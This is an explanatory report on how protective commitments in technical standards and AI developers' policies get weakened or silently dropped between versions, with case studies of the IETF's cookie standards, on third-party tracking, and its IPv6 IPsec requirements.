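# How protective commitments disappear between versions of technical standards and AI policies

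## How a new version can change a promise

A technical standard is a published set of rules that lets products from different makers work together or sets a minimum level of safety or security. Standards cover the size of shipping containers, the layout of email addresses and the way browsers encrypt connections to banks. Many also contain promises to people, such as that software will ask before it shares their data. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish similar promises about the tests they will run on new models or the uses they will forbid. A new version of any of these documents can keep a promise, tighten it, soften it or leave it out, and someone who reads only the newest version cannot tell which has happened.

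### Who writes the rules, and whom they reach

Formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write some standards, and industry consortia with no government authority write others. Occasionally, a single company writes one that other companies adopt. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, use this division to compare the internet's protocols (the rules by which computers format and exchange data) with newer ones for AI systems. They count the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most internet protocols, among the consortia. Governments have no reserved seats there, and according to the IETF's *About RFCs*, software developers, hardware makers and network operators adopt its specifications voluntarily.

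Device makers adopt protocols voluntarily because a protocol becomes more useful with every additional user, and a maker who departs from it risks selling a device that cannot connect to the others. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, whoever defines the specification therefore has considerable power over everyone who builds on it, even without formal authority.

A protective clause can reach people who never read it. When an engineer builds the clause into a phone, the phone asks its owner for permission. Without the clause, the engineer may still build the prompt, but the standard doesn't call for it. The owner has no contract with the people who wrote the standard and usually doesn't know it exists. *RFC Editor Model (Version 3)* (Hoffman and Rossi, 2026), which sets the current policy for the IETF's document series, requires the series' publishers to treat "consumers" of the documents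 as a group separate from their writers. But it defines consumers as people who read the documents to understand, implement, critique or research them, which excludes the phone's owner.

Unlike a standards body, which writes rules for others to follow, an AI developer writes rules for itself and can change them alone. Its policies include the frontier safety framework, which covers catastrophic risks from its most capable models; the model specification, which describes how it intends its models to behave; and the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with them. In this report, a *commitment* is a statement in a standard or policy that binds someone to a protective practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

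### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The IETF publishes its work in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which began in 1969 and now runs to more than 9,000 documents. In many of them the strength of a commitment hangs on a few capitalised words. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, fixed their meanings. An invented rule for messaging apps shows how much depends on them:

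- The app MUST ask the user before it uploads the address book.
- The app SHOULD ask the user before it uploads the address book.
- The app MAY ask the user before it uploads the address book.

If the rule uses MUST, which Bradner defines as "an absolute requirement", an app that uploads without asking violates the standard. If it uses SHOULD, the maker may ignore it for "valid reasons in particular circumstances", provided the maker has understood and weighed the full implications. The definition doesn't require the maker to record those reasons or show them to anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether a company weighed the implications. If the rule uses MAY, asking is "truly optional", and an app that never asks still conforms.

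Words like these are called *requirement keywords*. A standard defines how strong each one is, so replacing one with another changes the obligation. The change is easy to overlook because the topic stays in the same paragraph, and a search for "address book" finds it in both versions.

Bradner warned that the security effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle", and asked authors to explain them, since most implementers were not present for the discussions behind the text. In the same memo, he told authors to use the keywords sparingly, where interoperation requires them or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. A rule about consent can qualify as a limit on harmful behaviour. But Bradner's example of harm is a computer that resends its messages too often, and an editor who thinks protocols should not deal with privacy could cite the same passage to justify softening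 the rule.

How much a keyword binds also depends on its capitalization and on the status of the document. Documents that follow the current convention, including Hoffman and Rossi's, give the keywords their defined meaning only in capitals, so an editor who changes "MUST" to "must" removes its defined force. Bradner notes that a document's status modifies the force of the words. Many RFCs are not standards, and a MUST loses much of its authority when it moves from a standard into an informational RFC.

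Company policies rarely define their verbs, so anyone comparing versions has to supply a scale of how strongly each verb commits the company. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, ranks "must", "will" and "commit to" highest, along with plain statements of practice such as "we test every model". Below them come "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Bradner, by contrast, treats RECOMMENDED as equivalent to SHOULD and ranks it above MAY. The difference makes sense because a company that recommends a practice to its industry has not promised to follow it.

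### Three ways to publish a new version

An RFC keeps its number and wording. When the IETF wants different rules, it publishes a new RFC under a new number, which either *obsoletes* the old one entirely or *updates* parts of it. The record page for Bradner's memo now carries the line "Updated by RFC 8174", but the 1997 text is unchanged. If someone finds a mistake, the IETF lists the correction separately. Nobody can add a later notice to the plain-text copy of an RFC, so a reader who opens that copy sees no sign that a successor exists. Marking an RFC as obsolete also doesn't show which commitments were dropped, but readers can compare the two texts because both remain available.

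In 2025, *RFC Formats and Versions*, by Hoffman and Flanagan, replaced the written policy that "Once published, RFC Series documents are not changed." The publisher may now reissue an RFC, for instance to repair an error in the underlying file, but must preserve the meaning, keep a public record with a reason for each reissue, and archive the earlier copies. Hoffman and Flanagan acknowledge that an editing mistake could still change a rule.

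On an ordinary web page, by contrast, new text replaces the old at the same address, and the old text is gone unless someone saved it. For example, an older copy of the *Frequently Asked Questions* from the RFC Editor, which publishes the RFCs, has an entry on how to correct an error in a published RFC. The answer begins "You cannot!" The current page has neither that entry nor a note that it was removed.

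Overwriting a standard doesn't have to erase its history. The Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), which maintains the HTML standard, publishes Living Standards, which are single documents that an editor keeps changing in place. Under the WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, editors may make changes without further review if no substantive objection is outstanding. But every change appears in a public repository, and roughly every six months the editors publish a fixed snapshot, mainly so that participants can check it against their patents. A reader with patience and some technical skill can reconstruct the wording of any sentence on any day.

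The most confusing practice is *same-label replacement*, in which a publisher replaces a file with a changed one but keeps the same address or version number. Without a new number, readers have no reason to look for differences. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used convention for numbering software releases, forbids this practice and says that once a version is released, its contents "MUST NOT be modified". If a publisher doesn't follow this rule, two people can quote "version 1.1" accurately and still contradict each other. Zhu found nine such replacements among AI developers' safety frameworks.

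### One commitment, two versions

Suppose a photo-storage company publishes this in version 1 of its privacy policy:

> We will delete face data, including backups, within 30 days of a user's request. An outside auditor will check this every year and publish the result. If deletions run late, we will switch off face recognition.

Version 2 has this in the same place:

> We aim to delete face data within 90 days of a user's request. Our privacy team will check this every year and tell management the result. If deletions run late, we will take appropriate action.

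The second sentence covers the same subjects in the same order as the first, but differs in every respect that Zhu's definition of a *material change* covers. The scope no longer includes backups, the threshold has moved from 30 days to 90, and the responsible party is now a team inside the company. The strength has fallen from "will" to "aim to", disclosure goes to management instead of the public, and the consequence is now whatever the company finds appropriate. If the company had only replaced "delete" with "erase", the change would be rewording and not material.

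By convention, Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the rule, so dropping an item from it is material, while a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates the rule. A *weakening* is a material change after which the commitment requires less, and the clearest case is removing the commitment altogether. Suppose version 2 cut the deadline to 20 days but also dropped the backups. Zhu would count that as a weakening and flag it as mixed, even though a user who keeps no backups with the company would be better off. Counting mixed changes as weakenings favours finding weakenings, but the flag lets others recount without the mixed changes.

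*Relocation* moves a promise to a different document. For example, the company might move the audit clause from the privacy policy to a page called "Our security practices", which another department maintains. The promise still exists, but whether it binds the company as much as before depends on who may edit the new page, whether the law or a contract refers to it, and whether anyone who relied on the old document would think to look there.

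The *revision account* is what the company itself publishes about the revision. It may be a *redline*, which is a copy of the document with every textual change marked, a *changelog*, which lists the changes the company considers worth naming, or a version table or blog post. A redline of the photo policy would show 30 replaced by 90, along with every corrected comma, and readers would have to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the promise. A changelog could give them that information in an entry such as "Deletion deadline extended from 30 to 90 days; backups no longer covered", but it could also contain only the line "Clearer wording throughout".

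If that line were the whole account, all six changes would be *silent changes*, meaning material changes that the revision account does not identify. "Updated our deletion commitments" would be harder to classify, because readers could find the right paragraph from it but not learn that they had lost something there. Zhu records such lines as partial announcements and puts publishers who give no account at all in a separate category. "Silent" describes the public record and implies nothing about motive. The person who wrote the changelog may have listed the changes the team intended and not noticed the rest.

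### Text, announcement and practice

People arguing about revised policies tend to confuse three questions: whether the protection in the text changed, whether the publisher announced the change, and whether anyone's practice changed. Neither the wording nor the announcement determines what a company does. The photo company could weaken its promise, announce the change, and still delete face data within a week, as it always had. It could also leave the promise unchanged while its engineers quietly stopped honouring it.

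Comparing two versions shows whether the text changed, and checking the revision account against them shows whether the change was announced. Finding out whether practice changed requires software to inspect, an audit, or a record of incidents. Bucknall and colleagues note that the third parties who implement a standard can deviate from it, so neither the presence of a MUST in the text nor its deletion is good evidence of what products do.

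Written promises matter as well as practice, because outsiders need them to check a company's conduct. Zhu observes that if auditors read only the newest version, the standard they apply already includes every silent change. After version 2, for example, an auditor who finds the photo company deleting data on day 80 has no violation to report.

### Why the text has to be able to change

Standards sometimes need to change, either to fix mistakes or to keep up with technology. Early internet protocols gave computers no way to verify where a message came from, and by the late 1980s researchers had shown how an attacker could exploit this to run commands on other people's machines. The first protocol of the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, assumed one uniform network and could not handle radio and satellite links, so the ARPANET's operators switched it off on 1 January 1983. Van Kesteren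 (2014), an editor of web standards, defended living standards by arguing that they are maintained "as all software has to be".

Other rules fail because nobody follows them. Bucknall and colleagues describe Open Systems Interconnection, a rival to the internet's protocols that formal standards bodies developed with the backing of European governments and IBM. Its committees specified everything in advance, and the result was so complex that makers struggled to build products that worked together. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were coordinating their work by email over the protocols they meant to replace. In *Working mode*, van Kesteren calls a standard without working implementations "writing fiction". Similarly, a protective MUST that every maker ignores gives users false comfort, and deleting it can make the document more accurate.

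*The web is unversioned* (Moon and Guy, 2025) argues for continuous, incremental change and reminds contributors that removing a feature from the web takes significantly more effort than adding one. A plausible reason is that existing websites depend on the feature and would break without it. Protective clauses are seldom as hard to remove. When a standard drops a consent requirement, web pages still load, and the people who lose the protection don't usually read the standard.

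Critics of living standards have raised two practical objections. The first is that only companies able to pay a team can follow a text that keeps changing. Van Kesteren replied in 2014 that editors change a specification only when something is wrong or the community wants a new feature. That may be true, but it concerns how often the text changes. It does not help readers find out what changed, and the readers a clause protects have no team to check for them. Niwa (2014), an engineer at Apple, raised the second objection, that after five or ten years nobody can tell which version of the text a given piece of code was written to follow. The usual remedy is a *dated reference*, a citation of one fixed edition. It preserves the old commitment for whoever cites it, but it also keeps old errors in force.

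The IETF's revision of its own rule on stability shows that a publisher can change a commitment openly. While the change was still a draft, the RSAB, the board that approves such policies, drew "special attention" to it in its *Extended Community Call for Comments* (2024). When Hoffman and Rossi added the new rule to the 2026 policy, they opened the document with a list of every change, printed the old sentence above the new one, and told readers not interested in the changes to skip ahead.

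## Web cookies: the rule against third-party tracking that left the standard

The IETF gave much less explanation when it replaced its cookie standard in 2011. For fourteen years, its standards had required browsers to refuse cookies that let advertisers track people across sites, unless the user chose to allow them. The new standard left that choice to browser makers. Most people noticed no change because the two browsers that dominated the web in the late 1990s had never followed the rule by default.

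### How an advertiser recognises a reader

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives a browser to store and send back on later visits. Browsers fetch pages over HTTP, which treats each request as independent, so an online shop needs cookies or some substitute to keep track of a customer's basket from one page to the next. Netscape added cookies to its Navigator browser in 1994 at the request of a business customer.

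The trouble comes from pages that contain material from other companies. Suppose someone opens an article on news.example, and the page includes an advertisement from ads.example:

1. The browser requests the article from news.example. The page it gets back contains an instruction to load an image from ads.example.
2. The browser requests that image without asking the reader. The request normally includes the address of the article.
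3. The advertiser's server sends the image along with a cookie, "id=4471", which the browser stores under the name ads.example.
4. The next day the reader looks up a symptom on clinic.example, which shows advertisements from the same company. The browser requests another image from ads.example and attaches "id=4471".

The advertiser can now tell that the person who read the article also looked up the symptom. It doesn't know her name, but if she later gives it to a site that shares data with the advertiser, the advertiser can link her whole history to her name. She never chose to visit ads.example and may not know it exists. The cookie in step 3 is a *third-party cookie* because it comes from a company other than the one whose page she opened. If her browser refused it, she would still see both advertisements, but the advertiser would treat her as a new visitor in step 4.

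### The rule of 1997 and 2000

*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), published as RFC 2109, was the IETF's first cookie standard. It sorted requests by whether the user could see in advance where each one would go. Clicking a link is "verifiable" if the browser shows the link's address when the pointer rests on it, while an image that loads by itself is "unverifiable".

For an unverifiable request, the browser could use cookies only if the page the user opened had already sent or received a cookie that also covered the image's server. A cookie from news.example could never cover ads.example, so the browser had to refuse the advertiser's cookie. Browser makers could offer a setting to override the rule, "so long as these override options default to 'off'".

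This wording blocked more cookies than intended. If the article came without a cookie, the newspaper's own image server couldn't set one either. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 2000), published as RFC 2965, replaced the earlier standard of the same title and corrected the mistake. It limited the rule to "third-party" hosts, roughly those outside the domain of the site the user had opened. When an unverifiable request went to such a host, the browser "MUST disable all cookie processing". The new standard kept the condition that any override start in the "off" position.

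Strictly speaking, the correction weakened the rule by narrowing its scope, but a browser that followed either version would have refused the cookie in step 3. The 2000 text also made the wording firmer by adopting the capitalized keywords and definitions from Bradner's memo on requirement keywords. RFC 2109 had come out a month before that memo, so its lower-case "must" had no defined strength.

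### Why the browsers left third-party cookies on

David Kristol of Bell Labs led the small group that began drafting the standard in December 1995. Lou Montulli, who had designed Netscape's cookies, was a member. Another participant, Koen Holtman, realized that cookies attached to embedded images could be used to profile what people read, and he persuaded the others that Europeans in particular would object. The group wrote its rule in February 1996, knowing almost nothing about the advertising networks that were then forming. DoubleClick, which later opposed the rule, had incorporated only a month earlier.

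Objections came late. In August 1996, during the final review, Paul Grand complained that the rule would hurt web commerce by interfering with outside advertising services. Harald Alvestrand, a member of the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee that approves IETF standards, replied that he couldn't see how being unable to track users would hurt those services much. Advertising networks protested more strongly after the standard was published. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued in March 1997 that refusing third-party cookies by default was practically a ban, since 99% of people would see no reason to change the setting.

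Merriman was probably right that almost nobody changes a default, but this also counts against his own preference. Leaving third-party cookies on would then let advertisers track almost everybody, whether or not those people would have agreed to it. Supporters of the rule also pointed out that a network could still send advertisements to any page, but would have to choose them without a record of the reader's visits elsewhere.

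The group looked for a compromise. Dan Jaye proposed "certified cookies", which would carry a signed statement of how the sender meant to use the data. Auditors would check that senders kept to their statements, and users could tell their browsers which uses to accept. In 2000, Kristol and Montulli left room for something like this by noting that later mechanisms might automate exceptions to the third-party rule under controlled conditions.

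In October 1997 Kristol removed the privacy provisions, including the rule against third-party tracking, from the draft so that the group could settle the technical questions first. He noted in the draft that they were temporarily missing. Nobody commented when he restored them the following February. The IESG then held up the standard for more than two years, partly because some of its members wanted stronger privacy protection.

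By then Netscape had added a setting for refusing third-party cookies, apparently in response to the debate over the first standard, but had left the cookies on by default, as had Microsoft. Kristol attributed this to money, since both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses, many of which wanted targeted advertising.

A technical fault in the first standard also hurt adoption of the rule. Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers handled its new cookie fields differently, and Microsoft's could send back the wrong text. To avoid this problem, the 2000 standard introduced separate headers, Set-Cookie2 and Cookie2, for the new kind of cookie. Websites and browser makers each had little reason to adopt these headers before the other did. The clearest version of the privacy rule therefore appeared in a standard that the major browser makers largely ignored, for this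 and other reasons.

The harm the group had imagined in 1996 soon stopped being hypothetical. In January 2000, DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, a database marketing company, led to a US federal investigation after reports that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 web users without their knowledge.

### What took the rule's place in 2011

The replacement, RFC 6265, is again titled *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011). Barth calls third-party cookies "particularly worrisome" and explains how they let a company track people who never visit its site. But he gives browser makers "wide latitude to experiment" instead of telling browsers to refuse these cookies, and adds that the document "does not endorse any particular third-party cookie policy". In another section, he writes that a browser MAY leave cookies out of a request, and gives third-party requests as an example.

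Refusing third-party cookies by default went from a MUST in the 2000 standard to a MAY in the 2011 standard. A browser that sent them by default, in violation of the earlier standard, therefore conformed to the later one on this point without any change to its code.

The same revision also weakened or removed other protections. The earlier text stated several of them with SHALL, which Bradner defines as equal to MUST.

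| What the user could expect | RFC 2965 (2000) | RFC 6265 (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| A way to switch off all cookies | Browsers SHALL provide it | Browsers SHOULD provide it |
| A way to tell whether a site is keeping track of the session | Browsers SHALL provide it | Not among the user controls |
| Control over which domains may save cookies | Browsers SHALL provide it | Browsers SHOULD let users manage stored cookies; deleting them by domain is an example |
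| An explanation of what a cookie is for | Websites SHOULD attach one | The comment fields are gone |

In his introduction, Barth asks the IETF to mark both earlier standards as historic, declares the second obsolete and withdraws the Set-Cookie2 and Cookie2 messages, but he doesn't mention the third-party rule. The table of contents lists no section on changes, and the section on third-party cookies doesn't mention that earlier standards had told browsers to refuse them. The RFC Editor's record for Kristol and Montulli names RFC 6265 as the successor but doesn't list what was dropped.

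This was a silent change by the definition used for AI policies, but it was reversible, since all three texts are still available. The topic had come up in drafting, since an early IETF draft, which describes itself as a "straw-man" with much text that is "completely wrong", still listed a section called "Sending Cookies in Unverifiable Transactions". The reasons for dropping it may be in the working group's public emails, but the people the rule was supposed to protect would be unlikely to look there.

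### Did an ignored rule protect anyone?

The case for Barth's revision is that it describes cookies as browsers and websites actually used them. He wrote that none of the three earlier descriptions, including Netscape's original one, did this. An engineer could use his instructions to build a browser that worked with ordinary websites, which would have been difficult with the 2000 standard alone. The rule against third-party tracking had been in the standards since 1997, but Netscape and Microsoft had not changed their defaults to follow it. Even a browser that obeyed the rule would have stopped only some of the tracking, because, as Barth notes, two cooperating websites can pass an identifier between them inside a web address.

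I doubt anyone could defend the old MUST as a description of how browsers behaved in 2011, and Barth had good reason not to repeat it. But that didn't require him to drop the rule without putting a recommendation in its place.

 

Barth's document makes recommendations as well as describing existing practice. It tells websites that they SHOULD encrypt and sign the contents of their cookies and SHOULD choose reasonable expiry dates for the sake of privacy, and he calls his advice to websites a "preferred subset" of what they were doing. He could have expressed a preference about third-party cookies in the same way. He reports that some browsers already refused to send third-party cookies and that others refused to accept them, so a SHOULD would have had working examples. When the IETF stopped requiring encryption in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol, it kept encryption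 as a recommendation.

The rule seems to have protected some users. Netscape's setting for refusing third-party cookies apparently came out of the argument over the rule, and people who found the setting could use it. Until the rule left the standard in 2011, critics could also say that a browser that accepted third-party cookies by default violated it, though this argument had not persuaded the largest browser makers.

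### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

RFC 6265 has two planned successors, both titled *Cookies*. The IESG (2025) approved the first, which engineers call 6265bis (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), as a Proposed Standard on 2 December 2025. Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) are editing the second, known as "layered cookies". Their July 2026 draft still refers to 6265bis by its nickname and not by an RFC number.

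Both drafts state, in the same words, that it is "RECOMMENDED" that browsers adopt a policy on third-party cookies that is "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit". RECOMMENDED has the same force as SHOULD, so this is firmer than the 2011 version, which left the choice to browsers, and weaker than the MUST of 2000. It is hard to say how much restriction this means in practice, because browser makers judge for themselves what compatibility permits. One that blocks no third-party cookies can answer that blocking them would break too many websites.

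The technical instructions of 6265bis contain a more exact protection. A website can give a cookie an attribute called SameSite. Unless its value is "None", the browser must not accept or send the cookie when requesting material embedded in another company's page. In the example above, a plain "id=4471" would therefore fail at step 3. The advertiser can get around this by adding "SameSite=None" and using an encrypted connection. The default is again "off", as it was in 1997, but the website that sets the cookie can now override it, rather than the user. The rule helps against accidental leaks and some attacks but does little against a company whose business is tracking.

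The layered draft would move part of this protection into separate browser specifications. Van Kesteren and Hofmann keep the step that filters cookies by their SameSite label, but they treat how browsers nest one page inside another as out of scope and expect those specifications to cover it. The filter would have to rely on them to determine whether a request counts as cross-site. Nottingham (2025), answering a question on the working group's mailing list, called the new draft "effectively a refactoring", a programmer's term for reorganising something without changing what it does. That may well be right, but anyone who wants to check the protection in future will need to read at least two documents.

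Neither draft fully recounts the rule's history in its discussion of privacy. Bingler and colleagues write that RFC 2109 and all its successors "warned against" using cookies to connect people's activity across sites, but RFC 2109 went further and directed browsers to refuse such cookies by default. The editors also consider it "too early to declare consensus" on how to limit the privacy risks, and expect future versions to adopt whatever has worked in browsers. In 1997, by contrast, the IETF published its rule first and waited for browser makers to follow it.

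### Protection by browser

Some browsers have gone further than the drafts call for. Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since March 2020. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and in 2022 it started keeping a separate store of cookies for each site a person visits. ads.example can still set a cookie on the news site, but Firefox won't send it back to ads.example from the clinic's site, so the advertiser can't use it to connect the two visits.

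In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome, the most widely used browser, would phase out third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the date several times while it developed other ways to target and measure advertising. Britain's competition authority supervised the plan because it was concerned that the change would favour Google's advertising business over its rivals. In July 2024 Google gave up the phase-out and proposed a prompt asking users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt too and kept Chrome's existing settings.

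The protection came back through products, though only for people who use certain browsers. For them it is more effective than the 1997 rule was, because the software enforces it. But it depends on the decisions of a few companies with different interests. Apple earns much less from web advertising than Google does. Apple and Google employees are also editing the drafts, which helps explain why the text recommends restriction in general and lets each browser maker decide how much.

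Google publicly announced that it would keep third-party cookies, reversing its plan to remove them. It didn't need to ask the IETF to change its wording, because a recommendation to be as restrictive as compatibility permits is loose enough to allow either choice.

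## Encryption in IPv6: from required to recommended

From 2006, the IETF's list of requirements for IPv6 devices included IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic. The list that replaced it in December 2011 only recommended IPsec. The IETF told readers about this change, which it had not done when it weakened a protective rule in the cookie standard the same year.

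### What the rule required

Data crosses the internet in packets, each labelled with the addresses of its sender and recipient. IPv6 is the version of the packet format designed to replace IPv4, which has too few addresses. IPsec can protect the packets of any program on a device, even if the program's developers didn't think about security. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which browsers use for secure websites, protects only programs that have it built in.

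IPsec has three main parts:

- The Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) encrypts a packet's contents and can also reveal tampering.
- The Authentication Header (AH) reveals tampering but encrypts nothing.
- Internet Key Exchange (IKE, now in its second version, IKEv2) lets two devices agree on secret keys. Without it or something similar, a person has to enter the keys on both devices by hand.

*IPv6 Node Requirements* (Loughney, 2006), published as RFC 4294, gathered the rules for IPv6 devices into one document. It specified that the IPsec architecture, ESP and AH each "MUST be supported". Manufacturers had to include IPsec, but using it was optional, so a laptop could meet the requirement and still send every packet unprotected.

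RFC 6434 (Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten, 2011) replaced his document, and RFC 8504 (Chown, 2019) then replaced RFC 6434. Both have the same title as his, *IPv6 Node Requirements*.

| | RFC 4294 (2006) | RFC 6434 (2011) | RFC 8504 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec as a whole | MUST | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| ESP | MUST | MUST, if the device has IPsec | Same as 2011 |
| AH | MUST | MAY, if the device has IPsec | Same as 2011 |
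| Automatic key management | SHOULD; MUST for some features | Part of IPsec, with IKEv2 as the default | Same as 2011 |
| Status of the document | Informational | Informational, with IETF consensus | Best Current Practice |

The later versions are stricter with manufacturers that do include IPsec. Under the 2006 version, their devices SHOULD follow the IETF's separate list of approved encryption algorithms. From 2011 they MUST follow it and MUST also be able to move to new algorithms when the list changes. Loughney's 2006 memo specified no standard "of any kind", while Chown's 2019 document belongs to a series in which the IETF publishes its formal recommendations. The 2019 document therefore has more authority than the 2006 memo, although it only recommends IPsec and the memo required it.

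### How the IETF announced the downgrade

Section 11 of RFC 6434 states that IPv6 previously "mandated implementation of IPsec" and downgrades that requirement to a recommendation (SHOULD). Jankiewicz and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Several security methods were in wide use by then, including TLS and Secure Shell (SSH), which administrators use to control remote machines. No single method suited every need, and IPsec was unlikely to displace the others. A device that runs only one or two applications might be secure enough with protection designed for those applications. Some sensors had hardware so limited that the full IPsec architecture was not justified.

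An appendix lists the changes since 2006, and item 6 reports a complete revision of the IPsec section, "downgrading overall recommendation to a SHOULD".

The appendix also warns readers not to rely on it as a comprehensive list. The warning was needed, because item 6 doesn't mention that AH had dropped two levels, from MUST to MAY. Item 5 is vague about a change to another protection, Privacy Extensions. IPv6 devices can build part of their address from a fixed identifier, which lets websites recognise a device as it moves between networks. Privacy Extensions prevent this by changing that part from time to time. In 2006 Loughney wrote that they SHOULD be supported, without limiting this to particular devices. Jankiewicz and colleagues limited the SHOULD to situations where a user is concerned about tracking, since a server in a data centre gains little from a changing address. The narrower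 rule is reasonable, but item 5 describes it only as adding "more nuance". In Zhu's study of AI safety frameworks, a line like that would count as a partial announcement.

Chown kept the explanation in RFC 8504 (2019). Section 13 explains that IPsec was once mandatory and that RFC 6434 changed this, and an appendix reprints the 2011 list of changes and its warning. A reader of RFC 8504 alone can therefore learn that the rule was once stronger and where to find the old text. Chown (2025) has since circulated a draft successor, which also has an appendix for changes.

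Some professionals missed the announcement anyway. In October 2015, nearly four years after the change, Mel Beckman (2015) wrote on a mailing list for network operators that equipment without IPsec was "not really IPv6". Sander Steffann, a network engineer, replied that Beckman seemed to be reading an old version of the requirements, and quoted section 11. Beckman accepted the correction.

### The argument in the working group

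The engineers who maintained IPv6 had argued about the change on their mailing list while RFC 6434 was in draft. Those in favour began with an inconsistency in the 2006 text. It required IPsec but only recommended automatic key management, although few organisations can enter keys by hand on every pair of devices that need to communicate. The text also required the IPsec architecture, which called for automatic key management, so it indirectly required what it elsewhere only recommended.

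Supporters also pointed out that other security methods had spread and that many kinds of devices now used internet protocols. They doubted that it made sense to require IPsec in a sensor or a music player, and noted that years of requiring it had not made every manufacturer comply.

A participant named Julien made the main counter-proposal, which was to make both IPsec and IKEv2 a MUST, "except for constrained devices" that could not support them. He agreed that very small devices might need an exemption but saw no reason to relax the requirement for all the others. He argued that applications could use TLS if it suited them, but that only IPsec protected the network layer and every device should be able to do that. Another opponent recalled that the IETF had introduced the mandate to move away from the many security methods that people rarely configured correctly or fully understood.

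Bob Hinden, co-author of the IPv6 specification, answered that Julien's exception was "the definition of SHOULD". He gave the example of a company that used IPv6 for its network of electricity meters and secured the traffic with IPsec, but entered the keys manually, which Hinden thought made sense for that company. His example is a good argument against requiring IKEv2 everywhere, but it also weakens his own side's claim that IPsec is of little use without automatic keys.

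Hinden's answer about the definition is less convincing, because the two wordings differ in who decides whether a device needs IPsec. Under Julien's wording, a laptop without IPsec would violate the requirement, since a laptop is powerful enough to run it. Under a SHOULD, the laptop's maker may decide that TLS is sufficient and doesn't have to justify this to anyone. Jankiewicz and colleagues give sensors and special-purpose devices as examples of justified exceptions, but they don't say that only such devices qualify.

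How much users lost depends on what the old rule had achieved. In the month RFC 6434 came out, Fernando Gont, a network security researcher, said on another mailing list that it was well understood that the old MUST had been mostly "words on paper", though he admitted he hadn't followed the IETF's discussion closely (Gont, 2011, *RIPE-501 replacement document*). Merike Käo, who co-wrote the purchasing guidance under discussion there, agreed that many IPv6 devices had lacked IPsec for years. She recalled a comment from 2008 that choosing MUST or SHOULD would make little difference to how many manufacturers added IPsec.

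Beckman had a different impression. He conceded that the rule had changed, but wrote that plenty of products from before 2011 had included IPsec and that the vast majority of IPv6 devices did by 2015. Neither he nor Käo offered figures. Both may be right, because manufacturers could have added IPsec over time, and a device that includes it may never use it.

### How a change in one standard reaches others

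AH became a MAY because of a third document, RFC 4301, which sets out the IPsec architecture and had already made AH optional in December 2005. When Loughney published his list four months later, he told manufacturers to support RFC 4301 but still made AH a MUST. That requirement remained for almost six years, until Jankiewicz and colleagues changed it to match RFC 4301, which they cited as the reason.

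There were good technical reasons to make AH optional. Many home and office routers perform network address translation (NAT), rewriting the addresses on packets so that several devices can share one address. AH includes those addresses in its check for tampering, so a rewritten packet looks forged to the recipient. *Requirements For IPv6 in ICT Equipment* (Käo, Žorž and colleagues, 2021) explains that it became common practice to use ESP with encryption turned off instead. ESP could then check the contents of a packet without the same problem.

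A reader who compares only the two lists of IPv6 requirements would see a protection change from MUST to MAY with little explanation. They would have to follow the citation to the architecture document, then look elsewhere to learn about the problem with NAT.

The IETF didn't change every document that mentioned IPsec. The 1998 IPv6 specification, which Loughney quotes, lists the IPsec protocols AH and ESP as parts of "a full implementation". Jankiewicz and colleagues wrote that their document didn't update the specifications of individual protocols, so it left that sentence unchanged. After December 2011, a device without IPsec could follow the new recommendations and still not be a full implementation under the 1998 specification.

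A requirement can also survive through references between standards. Routers within one organisation often use a protocol called OSPFv3 to tell each other which paths are open. The standard for securing those messages, RFC 4552, relies on IPsec. Žorž (2012) pointed out in *RIPE-501 replacement document ready again for another Last Call* that a buyer who asked for OSPFv3 with this protection was therefore still asking for IPsec, even if IPsec was listed as optional.

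### RIPE's purchasing guidance

A buyer can insist on a feature that the IETF only recommends. Jankiewicz and colleagues expected buyers to do this and cited the US government's purchasing profiles, which list the features that agencies require. Those profiles had drawn on the IETF's list. In an earlier exchange, a colleague argued that RFC 4294 was merely informational, so a MUST in it meant "basically nothing". Thomas Narten replied that the Defense Department's profile and a forthcoming civilian one relied heavily on it, and that these profiles would bind companies selling to the government.

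In Europe, many buyers turned to guidance from RIPE, an open forum of network operators. The 2012 edition of that guidance, *Requirements for IPv6 in ICT Equipment* (Käo, Žorž and Steffann), offers governments and large companies lists of standards to copy into a call for bids. It advises buyers to reject any product that lacks anything on the mandatory list. Optional features may earn a bidder extra points.

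The first edition, known as ripe-501, was stricter than the IETF. For computers and servers, it listed both IPsec and IKEv2 as mandatory, although Loughney had only recommended key management. It required an older version of IPsec and made the newer one optional. RIPE's web address for that edition now leads to the 2012 text, but RIPE's comparison of the first and current editions still shows the deleted lines.

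In October 2011, while the IETF was still planning its change, Steffann (2011) agreed with a reviewer in *Last call on the replacement of ripe-501* that the guidance should follow it. But on 23 December, after RFC 6434 was published, Žorž (2011) reported in *RIPE-501 replacement document* that all the authors wanted to keep IPsec mandatory except on mobile devices. They reasoned that the IETF had acted largely because of low-power hardware, and that this did not justify exempting servers, routers and firewalls.

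Those who replied disagreed with them. Eric Vyncke of Cisco, a network equipment maker, urged them to be realistic because "very few IPv6-nodes do IPsec". Ragnar Us (2011) agreed with Vyncke, though he thought IPsec would be nice to have.

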